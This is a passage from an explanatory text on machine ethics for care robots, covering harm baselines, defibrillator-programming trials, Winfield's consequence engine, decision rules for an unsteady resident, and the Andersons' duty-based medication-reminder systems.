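| Reference action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
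| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Leaving the patient untreated counts as harmless in the first row and as the most harmful option in the other two. Each reference action scores zero in its own row because an action cannot be worse than itself. Richens and colleagues stress that this zero does not make the reference action morally preferable. But if a designer makes "do nothing" the reference and tells the machine to avoid harm, inaction gains an advantage without any argument for it.

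How much the default favors doing nothing depends on how much extra weight the machine gives to harm. Richens and colleagues subtract λ × h from the value of each outcome, where h is the harm and λ is the machine's *harm aversion*. Suppose that treatment 2 is the only one available and harm is measured against no treatment. In every 100 patients, treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. If λ is above 3, a death the machine causes counts for more than four deaths it prevents, so it will leave the patients untreated, and 30 more in every 100 will die than if it had treated them.

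The choice between the two treatments can also flip when the reference changes, even if the patients, drugs and survival rates stay the same. If λ is 1 and the reference is no treatment, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. If the reference is instead treatment 2, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8.

*Counterfactual harm* offers no general method for choosing the reference, but in each of its examples the choice depends on a prior judgement about duty. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require, the natural reference is giving the treatment, so the omission counts as a harm. When a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the reference is doing nothing, so the harm is zero. Similarly, a woman who doesn't give a man her golf clubs has not harmed him, but a shop assistant who withholds clubs he has paid for has. People therefore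 have to decide whether inaction is neutral before they can use the formula, and defining a robot's sphere of responsibility would be one way to do so.

A rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action, but someone still has to set that level. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below the default level when an alternative could have led to a better one. This suits the mid-transfer case in one respect, because if the man's default is to arrive unhurt, any option that injures him can count as a harm, including locking the joints. Richens and colleagues object that this definition also makes treatment 1 harmful, because some of the patients who die after it would have lived on treatment 2. A more recent definition, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), again takes a baseline decision as an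 input.

At least three baselines are plausible for judging whether the robot harms the man it is holding in the air. If lowering him to the floor bruises his hip, it harms him compared with leaving him in bed. It also harms him compared with completing the transfer, as does holding him until his skin bruises. But if holding him would end in a fall from the robot's full height, lowering him prevents a much worse injury and so does him no harm compared with holding him.

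Where nobody has agreed on a reference, designers can repeat the calculation with each plausible one. If the same option ranks first every time, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the ranking changes, they can set λ to zero, which removes the reference from the calculation, so the machine chooses the action with the best expected result. This removes the hidden advantage for inaction, but it also makes the machine indifferent between treatments 1 and 2, which most doctors would find unacceptable. The remaining possibility is for the people responsible to choose a reference before the robot starts work and give their reasons, since leaving the setting at "do nothing" because it was the first value in a menu is also a choice of reference, but one made without reasons.

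### What implanted defibrillators show about waiting

An ICD has to decide alone whether to act, but doctors program the heart rate at which it starts treatment and how long the fast rhythm must last first. It can deliver a shock or antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of rapid pulses that may end a fast rhythm painlessly. A treatment is *inappropriate* if the device has mistaken something else, such as a fast rhythm that began in the upper chambers of the heart, for a dangerous rhythm of the lower chambers.

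The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether ICDs should treat fast heart rhythms less readily. Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three device settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All had received an ICD as a precaution, before any life-threatening arrhythmia. The table shows how long the device waited before treating a fast rhythm under each setting, and how the two cautious settings compared with the conventional one.

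| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more | Rate of first inappropriate treatment | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 76% lower | 44% lower, but not statistically significant |

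The cautious devices also gave fewer *appropriate* treatments, meaning treatments for rhythms that came from the lower chambers. Yet this did not lead to more patients being harmed, which suggests that many of the slower rhythms stop by themselves, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012). With conventional programming, doctors would have seen these rhythms stop after treatment and would probably have credited the device. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, a review of wearable defibrillators, also notes that ending an arrhythmia does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died. A randomised trial can compare two ways of programming the device across hundreds of patients, though it cannot show what would have happened to any one of them.

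The finding on deaths is less certain than the finding on inappropriate treatments. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis-generating and suggested that unnecessary pacing might itself be dangerous. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, by Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, re-examined the data because the cause of the lower mortality was still unclear. Stuart reports in *AHA* that Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

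Other studies support the finding on unnecessary treatment. In a second randomised trial, ADVANCE III, some devices waited until 30 of the last 40 heartbeats were too fast before treating the patient, instead of 18 of the last 24. Patients with the longer wait had fewer inappropriate shocks and fainted no more often, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. In the earlier PREPARE study, 9% of patients with cautious settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of the others.

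In an editorial on MADIT-RIT that Stuart quotes, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias, but expected more patients to survive overall. This policy is much more limited than doing nothing, because every device in the trial would still treat a very fast rhythm within seconds.

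Waiting worked because the conventional devices often misread the rhythm, many of the real arrhythmias ended without help, the treatment could do damage, and the patient could usually tolerate the extra seconds. None of this holds for ventricular fibrillation, which stops the circulation and rarely ends by itself. The benefit also varies between types of ICD. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber*, a later analysis of the OPTION trial, found that counting only shocks at 200 beats a minute or more, instead of 170, lowered the number of patients with inappropriate shocks among those whose device had a lead in one heart chamber, but made no difference for those with leads in two.

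A robot bringing tablets can treat a late vitamin like the slow rhythm that ends by itself, but it can't treat a late seizure drug that way. A lifting robot has even less reason to wait, because a failing motor does not repair itself and the man's weight stays on the arm. Its sensors can still raise a false alarm, so checking the reading for a fraction of a second may prevent a needless emergency descent. How long the check should take depends on how often the sensor is wrong and how quickly the arm can fail. Engineers can measure both on a test rig before the robot lifts anyone.

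## Predicting outcomes and choosing the least harmful option

To choose between holding the man, lowering him and carrying on, the lifting robot has to predict the outcome of each option and rank those outcomes. In 2014 a team in Bristol built a small robot that did both. Its predictions were crude, but its best-known failure came from how it used them. A lifting robot could fail in the same way.

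### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot that predicts what each available action would do to the robot and to people nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain theirs with a robot and a woman who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine works in four steps:

1. It lists the robot's possible next actions.
2. It simulates each action, together with the woman's likely movements.
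3. It scores the danger to the robot and to the woman. In the example, 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.
4. It applies a rule. If the woman is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe by default. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for her.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | Predicted result |
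|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The woman falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The woman falls into the hole |

The woman's danger depends on which action the robot takes, so the robot goes right and bumps into her. A robot that only avoided collisions would have let her fall. The team noticed the resemblance to Asimov's First Law but did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

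They tested the idea with e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across, using a second e-puck in place of the woman. The hole was virtual, and only the robot with the engine could detect it. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible destinations. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains that the physical robot chose between destinations with a weighted sum of scores, which gave much the same result as the if-then rule. The robot intercepted the other e-puck in every run, then continued to its own goal.

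### Two people in danger

The team then added a third e-puck as a second person, and both "people" headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

Even in the runs where the robot rescued neither e-puck, it had enough time to rescue one. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield describes the videos and says that the robot sometimes "dithers". It set off towards one e-puck, detected danger to the other almost immediately, and turned round. The engine made a fresh decision every half second with no memory of the last one, so a slight change in the positions could reverse the choice, and each turn used up time. The successful runs depended a good deal on chance, because small differences in when and where the e-pucks started often broke the tie.

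Simply running the engine less often would not have solved this, because its frequent restarts also corrected its mistakes. It assumed that the other e-pucks would travel in a straight line, but their paths were not quite straight.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing whom to save, but decided that such a rule should be based on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whose life comes first, but a weaker one for leaving the robot unable to stick to a decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as always going to the person on the left, would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failed runs.

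### Later versions and how a robot can commit to a choice

The 2014 robot is now mainly of historical interest. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the engine to small humanoid NAO robots. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) report that this version simulated only a sample of the possible actions.

Dennis and colleagues had meanwhile rebuilt the engine as a simple program that they could examine with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach. The robot's world was a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two people beside it. They proved that if the robot detected danger to a person and had a clear path to them, that person did not fall. But the first person never fell, while the second sometimes did, although nobody had decided that the first mattered more. This happened because the robot always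 made the same opening move, which left the hole between it and the second person whenever both people were in danger.

The NAO robot in Bremner, Dennis and colleagues' *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* first simulates the destinations that its ordinary controller proposes. If all of them leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the person. The robot then compares its options in a fixed order of priority: danger to the person, obedience to any command, danger to itself, and practical matters such as walking distance, which counts because a NAO may fall over on the way.

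Proving that the program keeps to this order was slow. With two options, the model checker needed less than a minute for each property. With three, the team stopped the check after a week, then added assumptions that cut the time to about three days. The proof also covers only the robot's choice, not the accuracy of the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the man will land softly, the robot can follow its rules and still break his hip.

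Bremner and colleagues designed their robot to treat two options as equal when both are good enough, so that small changes in sensor readings would not reverse a decision. For example, two routes that both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger count as equally safe. However, when both options fall short of that distance, the robot still compares them exactly, and a tiny change can reverse the choice. The threshold therefore helps least when every option is bad, as it is partway through a transfer.

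Control engineers have other ways to make a machine commit to a choice. One is a switching margin. If H is the predicted harm and the robot is already carrying out action a, it changes to action b only if

H(a) − H(b) > δ

where δ is a margin that the designers set. Suppose that the robot is lowering the man at a predicted harm of 12, and a new reading puts carrying on at 11. With a margin of 3, it keeps lowering him. If a nurse then pushes the wheelchair right up to him and the harm of carrying on drops to 5, it switches. A margin that is too wide would make it ignore the nurse.

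Designers can also set a minimum time that the robot must stick with a choice, or include the time lost by turning back in every simulation. Planning a sequence, such as rescuing one person and then the other, would have worked even better for the e-puck, because it saved both by accident in three runs.

Winfield later reported in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that Vanderelst had turned a helpful NAO into an aggressive one by reversing the sign of a single value. The robot needs the same predictions to injure someone as to protect them. Because hackers or unscrupulous manufacturers could change such a value, Winfield seriously doubted that ethical decisions should be built into safety-critical robots. A lifting robot needs some fallback for a failing arm, so in this case his argument is mainly a reason to protect the settings.

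### A catalogue of harms

The e-puck needed information about only one hazard, which was equally dangerous to everyone. In a care home, a dish of peanuts is safe for some residents but could kill one who is allergic to them.

Hutler and colleagues describe a *harm ontology*, a catalogue of harms that links hazards to people's vulnerabilities. One of them is developing it as a network of facts. Computer vision identifies the objects in a room and their attributes, along with the people and their vulnerabilities. The network then connects the objects' attributes to each person's vulnerabilities. For example, a loose rug has an edge that can catch a foot, and a resident who shuffles is likely to trip on it, so the robot infers that the rug is a danger to her but not to the nurse.

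The catalogue should also include emotional harm, financial loss and damage to a person's dignity or reputation. A robot cannot predict these by simulating movement. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation predicts physical safety well but is not effective at identifying risks to a person's free will. It may also miss privacy risks in a small group such as a family and its carers. They propose a separate source of evidence for each kind of harm. For example, a physics simulator could estimate how hard the man will land, while another part of the system checks whether he has asked the robot not to touch him.

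### Calibrated probabilities

The 2014 engine predicted one outcome for each action. A care robot can estimate how likely each injury is by simulating the same action many times with slightly different loads, grips and reactions. At the e-puck's speed of about 30 simulations every half second, 100 simulations of one action would have taken about 1.7 seconds. Computers are much faster now, but a frightened person's body is much harder to simulate than a wheeled robot.

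The probabilities must also be *calibrated*, meaning they match how often events actually happen. If a robot predicts a 10% chance of a fall on 1,000 occasions, about 100 should end in a fall. Calibration is easy to check for common events such as bruises, but difficult for rare, severe injuries, because researchers cannot deliberately injure frail people to collect more data. A prediction of 10% may also be accurate on average across all residents but far too low for those with dementia.

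### An unsteady resident

The choice rules are easiest to compare on one example. A resident with dementia, who is unsteady on her feet, starts to get up from her armchair. No nurse is near enough to help. A humanoid robot can do one of four things:

- **Catch:** move beside her and take hold of her if she sways.
- **Block:** stand close in front of the chair, so that she can only sit down again.
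- **Call out:** ask her to sit down and wait for a nurse.
- **Stay still:** do nothing.

The numbers below are invented. A bruise counts as 5 points of harm, a broken wrist as 40, a broken hip as 100 and the robot falling on top of her as 300. The last column gives the chance that the robot itself causes an injury, for example by gripping her too hard or startling her.

| Action | Unhurt | Bruise (5) | Broken wrist (40) | Broken hip (100) | Robot falls on her (300) | Injury caused by the robot |
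|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 67.5% | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% | 30.5% |
| Block | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Call out | 82.5% | 10% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Stay still | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If the robot blocks her, she can only fall back into the chair, which prevents a broken hip, but she may hurt her wrist pushing against it. Each of the four actions is the best choice under at least one reasonable rule.

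### Lowest expected harm

The most familiar rule is to multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the lowest total:

H(a) = Σ P(o | a) × s(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and s(o) is its severity. For catching her, the sum is (0.30 × 5) + (0.02 × 100) + (0.005 × 300) = 5. Blocking scores 7, calling out 8 and staying still 11, so the robot catches her.

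This result depends heavily on how often the robot falls on her, which is rare. If it did so in 1.2% of catches instead of 0.5%, catching would score 7.1 and blocking would be better. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.2%, engineers would need about 250 test catches in a row without such a fall. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would still have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one fall in those 250 catches, and would then need a longer test.

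The rule can also go wrong when every number is right. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot that has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to reach its charging station afterwards. In a version with invented numbers, two more patients each have an 80% chance of needing resuscitation later, and the robot always succeeds if it has power. Resuscitating now saves one life, while recharging saves 1.6 on average. Under the rule, the robot should therefore recharge and leave the patient to die.

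Baum and colleagues reply that some ethicists would reject this outright. They add that even the other ethicists should not want such a robot, because nobody who saw it leave would trust it again. A defender of the rule could count that loss of trust as another harm. Baum and colleagues accept that a full moral agent would count it, but a hospital robot is not one, and they would rather give it explicit limits.

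### Avoiding the worst case

A more cautious designer could ignore the probabilities and look only at the worst thing each action might lead to. The robot then chooses the action whose worst outcome is least severe:

choose the a that minimises max s(o), over every outcome o that could follow a

The worst outcome is 300 for catching, 100 for calling out or staying still, and 40 for blocking. The robot blocks her, even though blocking injures her more often than any other action, because the rule doesn't account for the likelihood of injury.

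Choosing the action with the least harmful worst outcome is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, as with a new robot that has never caught a real person. But people can die in almost any fall, and a robot standing in someone's way can topple too. If the designers add a one-in-a-million chance of death to every row of the table, all four actions have the same worst outcome and the rule cannot rank them. The designers must then decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count, which again requires estimating probabilities.

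A compromise is to average the harm over the worst few per cent of cases. For the worst 5%, blocking averages 40 points and catching 72.5, so the robot still blocks her. For the worst 20%, blocking averages about 31 and catching about 22, so it catches her. The percentage effectively sets how cautious the robot is, and the designers need a reason for the value they choose.

### Ranked rules and the least serious violation

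A designer can rank the robot's rules by importance instead of adding harms together. When the robot can't obey all of them, it breaks the least important one, or breaks an important one as little as possible.

The best-developed versions of this approach come from research on self-driving cars. In *minimum-violation planning*, which Jana Tumova, Emilio Frazzoli and colleagues developed in 2013, a planner measures how much each route violates each rule and looks for the smallest violation, starting with the most important rules. A car may then cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, but only for as long as necessary. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks*, in which each rule has a function that scores how badly a manoeuvre breaks it. Designers can leave two rules unranked if they have no good reason to put one above the other, but the car may then be left with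 several options that the rulebook can't rank.

With a complete ranking, the procedure is a series of filters:

1. Keep the actions that violate the top rule least.
2. Among those, keep the ones that violate the next rule least.
3. Continue until one action is left or the rules run out.

Dennis and colleagues use the same kind of filter, with people ranked above robots. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system that ranks an unmanned aircraft's plans by the principles they violate. Its developers checked that it picks a plan that violates a principle only when all the other plans are worse.

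Suppose the robot's top rule is that it must not cause an injury, and its second is that the unsteady resident must not break a hip or suffer anything worse. Staying still is the only action with no chance of breaking the top rule, so the robot does nothing, and she has a 10% chance of breaking her hip. Calling out would cut this to 7.5%, but the filter has removed that option because it has a 1% chance of startling her into an injury.

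The main weakness of strict ranking is that a trivial difference on a high rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. A threshold like the one Bremner and colleagues use can help. If the designers accept any chance of causing an injury up to 2%, calling out and staying still tie on the top rule, and the second rule selects calling out. If they instead swap the two rules and drop the threshold, the robot takes a third action, blocking her, because only that carries no risk of a broken hip.

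Another problem is that Dennis and colleagues' filter adds up the danger scores of everyone in the same group. With the 2014 scores, three people in low-speed collisions total 12 and one person's fatal fall scores 10, so the robot would let one person die to prevent three low-speed collisions.

Uncertainty makes ranking harder still. Baum and colleagues' hospital robot has a principle that it must answer high-priority requests even if this empties its battery. But patients might exaggerate, so the robot receives only the probability that a request is urgent and cannot tell whether the principle applies. Baum and colleagues propose weighting each principle by its importance and by the probability that it applies. Depending on the weights, several minor principles may then outweigh a major one, which a strict ranking is meant to prevent.

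### Double effect

Expected harm and the worst case depend only on outcomes, so they are comparatively easy to program. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, but it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues.

The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, also distinguishes harms by how they come about. It allows someone to cause harm as a foreseen side effect, but not as a means to an end. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain even if it might shorten his life, but may not end the pain by killing him.

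*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes HERA, a project that combines several ethical theories in one system. Its developers, Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, turned double effect into conditions that a program can check against a causal model, a diagram of what leads to what. In simplified form, an action a is permissible if it passes four tests, where u is the moral value of an action or effect:

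- **The action is not bad in itself:** u(a) ≥ 0.
- **The robot aims at something good and at nothing bad:** every goal has u ≥ 0 and at least one has u > 0.
- **No harm is a means to the good:** no effect with u < 0 causes an effect with u > 0.
- **The good outweighs the harm:** the total value of the effects is above zero.

A robot's aim is the result its program searches for, so the second test doesn't require assuming that the robot has a mind. Bremner and colleagues still see a difficulty for any ethics based on motives, because it requires attributing mental states to a machine.

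If the robot catches the resident, any bruises are a side effect, because a grip that left no mark would hold her just as well. This option passes the tests if the injuries it prevents outweigh the bruises. Blocking her works by confining her, so if the designers count confinement as a harm, the robot is using that harm to keep her safe, which fails the third test. Calling out passes all the tests. Staying still fails the second test unless leaving her free to move counts as a good that the robot aims at.

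Double effect therefore doesn't select a single action, so designers have to add another rule to choose between catching her and calling out. If that rule is to minimize expected harm, the robot catches her.

The third test goes wrong when a small harm is the only means to a great good. If the resident were about to walk through an open door onto a steep staircase, nearly everyone would want the robot to stand in the doorway, but the test forbids this too. It would also forbid surgery, where the cut is the means, unless the designers, like Hutler and colleagues, don't count a cut the patient has agreed to as a harm. The test's result then depends largely on how the designers described the action before the program ran.

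### Uncertainty about which moral view is right

The designers, nurses, residents and families may all be unsure which of these rules is right. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. It differs from uncertainty about outcomes because it would remain even if the robot could predict exactly what would happen.

One response is to give each moral view a probability of being right and add up the scores that each view gives to an action:

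V(a) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ is the probability that view i is right, and vᵢ(a) is how good action a is according to that view. Suppose the designers take two views seriously. On the injury view, only expected harm matters, so the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. On the non-interference view, the robot should not touch or obstruct someone who hasn't agreed to it. The scores for this view are again invented.

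| Action | Injury view | Non-interference view | Total if both are equally likely | Total if the injury view is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 | **0.72** |
| Block | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Call out | 0.50 | 0.90 | **0.70** | 0.66 |
| Stay still | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If both views are equally likely to be right, the robot calls out, although neither view ranks that action first. If the injury view is slightly more likely to be right, the robot catches her instead. It would be hard to justify a probability of 60% over one of 50%, and even harder to show that a score of 1 means the same on both scales. If one view treats any unwanted touch as infinitely bad, the robot always follows that view, however unlikely it is to be right.

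*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) describes another procedure, which avoids assigning probabilities to moral views. It builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of judging a choice by imagining how it would look in hindsight after each of its major possible outcomes. The program builds arguments for and against the choice from the standpoint of each outcome, and it can use several ethical theories. *Regret* here means that the reasoning behind the choice was flawed given what was known at the time, so a bad outcome alone does not make a choice wrong.

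*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) gives the example of choosing between beauty care and research that might save lives. Someone who chose beauty care may regret missing the chance to save lives, but someone whose research failed has nothing to regret, because they accepted the risk of failure when they chose it.

In the resident's case, the procedure gives a strong argument against staying still. If she breaks her hip, anyone looking back will point out that a few words might have prevented it at little risk. The procedure is less helpful for choosing between catching her and calling out. Each can end in an injury that the other might have avoided, so someone still has to decide which arguments are stronger.

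*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method from single choices to plans and tests it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. People can rank moral theories, giving the same rank to those they can't decide between. The planner also accounts for the decisions that will follow, whereas most existing systems pick the action that looks best now.

Looking ahead may help the resident more than any refinement of the rules, because the robot can choose more than once. It can call out while it moves to her side, and take hold of her only if she sways. This gives her a chance to sit down by herself, and the robot is already close enough to help if she does not. The robot has less opportunity to act in stages in the mid-transfer case, but it might still hold the man while it measures the failing arm, then lower him while it has enough strength to do so gently.

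## Weighing duties to a patient: the refused-medication case

When the woman in the medicine case does not take her tablets, the robot can accept this, remind her again later or report it to a nurse. It usually has minutes or hours to decide, whereas a robot holding a man has seconds. The choice is still hard because each option serves one duty to her and may breach another.

| Option | Serves | May breach |
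|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | Respect for autonomy | Beneficence, because she goes without the drug |
| Remind her later | Beneficence, and autonomy too if she only wanted more time | Autonomy, once the reminders become pressure |
| Report it | Beneficence | Autonomy, because the robot goes over her head, and justice, if the call takes a nurse away from someone who needs her more |

Nonmaleficence, the duty not to cause harm, is harder to apply. If the nurses stopped checking her tablets when the robot arrived, a robot that silently accepts her refusal has made her less safe than she was before. Its silence does much less harm if a nurse still counts the tablets every evening.

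The right option depends on the drug. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, use a missed dose as one of seven test scenarios. If missing the dose could kill the patient, they suggest a few more reminders and then an alert, but if the drug is a painkiller, the robot could leave the choice to the patient. The number of missed doses also matters, because one late blood-pressure tablet is usually minor but a week without them can be serious.

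Her reason for refusing matters at least as much. She may be in the middle of a conversation, or have forgotten that she agreed to the drug. She may believe a false rumour about it, or have decided after long thought that the side effects are not worth it. She may be right that these are the wrong tablets, in which case a robot that keeps urging her to take them is dangerous.

### Scoring duties and learning from cases

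Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have worked on this problem since the mid-2000s. They start from the theory of W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, people should keep their promises, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm.

Ross relied on intuition to resolve conflicts between duties. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a rule that a machine could apply, and proposed learning it from cases on which ethicists already agree.

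The MedEthEx program advises a health worker whose competent adult patient has refused a treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action receives a score for nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, but not for justice. Scores range from −2 for seriously violating the duty to +2 for satisfying it most fully.

Accepting a refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Nonmaleficence is therefore broader here than a duty not to cause harm, because allowing harm also violates it.

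Autonomy has only three possible scores here. Trying again scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A fully autonomous refusal has to meet three conditions:

- The patient understands her condition and what is likely to happen without treatment.
- She is free enough of outside pressure, such as a pushy relative or a lack of money.
- She is free enough of inner pressure, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear.

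The Andersons and Armen trained the program on four cases. The table lists scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Refusal | Better action | Its scores | Scores of the other action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, +3 |
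| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, by a man who wrongly believes he has no cancer | Try again | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, by a man whose refusal stems from depression | Try again | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 |

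Swapping the two actions in each case gives four negative examples, in which the program must not prefer the first action. A learning algorithm then looks for a principle that fits all eight. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe how a later version of the software does this:

1. It starts with a principle so general that every action counts as better than every other.
2. It raises the minimum difference that each duty must reach, until the principle rejects every negative example.
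3. If this also rejects a positive example, it adds an alternative clause that lets the example back in.
4. It repeats the process whenever the ethicist enters a new case.

MedEthEx learned four clauses. Writing ΔN, ΔB and ΔR for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

- **Clause 1:** ΔR ≥ 3
- **Clause 2:** ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔR ≥ −1
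- **Clause 3:** ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔR ≥ −2
- **Clause 4:** ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔR ≥ −2

### A complete calculation

Suppose the woman's tablets prevent seizures, and she refuses them because a neighbour told her they were poison. Missing them could do her severe harm, and taking them would improve her life somewhat. Her refusal rests on a false belief, so it is not fully autonomous. The scores are:

- **Try again:** +2, +1, −1
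- **Accept:** −2, −1, +1

Subtracting the values for accepting from those for trying again gives differences of +4, +2 and −2. These satisfy clause 3, because 4 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2. The reverse subtraction gives −4, −2 and +2, which satisfy none of the clauses, so the worker should try again.

Now suppose she understands the risk of seizures and has decided the drug makes her too drowsy to enjoy her days. Accepting her refusal then scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1, and nothing else changes. Subtracting the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting gives −4, −2 and +3, which satisfies clause 1. The reverse subtraction gives +4, +2 and −3, which fails every clause. The worker should now accept her refusal, even though she might have a severe seizure.

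Three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal give 18 possible cases. The four clauses determine the outcome of every case, and the results fit in a small table.

| If she goes without the drug | Refusal fully autonomous | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, and little or no benefit lost | Accept | Accept |
| No harm, but a major benefit lost | Accept | Try again |
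| Any harm | Accept | Try again |

The principle gives harm more weight than lost benefit. Even slight harm justifies another attempt, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is major. Anderson and colleagues see this as support for Ross, who thought nonmaleficence the stronger duty. But the program learned the principle from cases they chose and from answers that came partly from the ethicist on their own team. The principle is therefore useful evidence that those judgements are consistent, but it gives little independent reason to think they are right.

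### From adviser to reminder robot

MedEthEx could ask a health worker for the scores. A robot that acts alone has to work them out for itself. The Andersons built a prototype on Nao, a small humanoid robot, which finds the patient, brings the medicine, talks to her and emails an overseer if necessary. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, which the Andersons wrote, explains that the overseer, usually a doctor, enters the following information:

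- when the drug is due
- the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, and how long that harm would take to develop
- the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long it would take to lose that benefit

The robot recalculates its scores as time passes, so it makes a series of smaller decisions instead of one difficult one. If the patient refuses a vitamin, the harm score stays at zero and the robot may never email anyone. If the patient refuses a seizure drug, the harm score worsens through the afternoon. Eventually the robot prefers giving another reminder to staying silent, and later it prefers reporting the refusal to waiting.

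Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a learned principle for whether to notify the overseer. Harm and autonomy now range from −1 to +1, and benefit from −2 to +2. ΔH is the difference in how well the two actions prevent harm, and ΔB and ΔR have the same meaning as before. Notifying is preferable to staying silent if:

- ΔH ≥ 1, or
- ΔB ≥ 3, or
- ΔH ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔR ≥ −1.

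In the example, notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and staying silent scores the opposite. The differences are +2 and −2, so the robot notifies. If the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, notifying might score 0 for preventing harm, +1 for doing good and −1 for respecting autonomy, and staying silent might score 0, −1 and +1. The differences are then 0, +2 and −2, which satisfy none of the conditions, so the robot stays silent.

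The same paper describes an imagined day in the life of a larger robot called ETHEL. A resident deep in conversation tells her he will take his medicine later, and she accepts because little is at stake. When she returns, he will soon be in pain without the drug, but he ignores her. She explains this, gets no answer and tells a nurse.

This principle gives a different result from the one MedEthEx learned in the case of the woman with the seizure tablets. MedEthEx would advise accepting her refusal, but the robot would report it. The first condition of the robot's principle depends only on harm, and the scale has no higher score for respecting a fully autonomous refusal, so her careful decision counts for no more than the resident's inattention.

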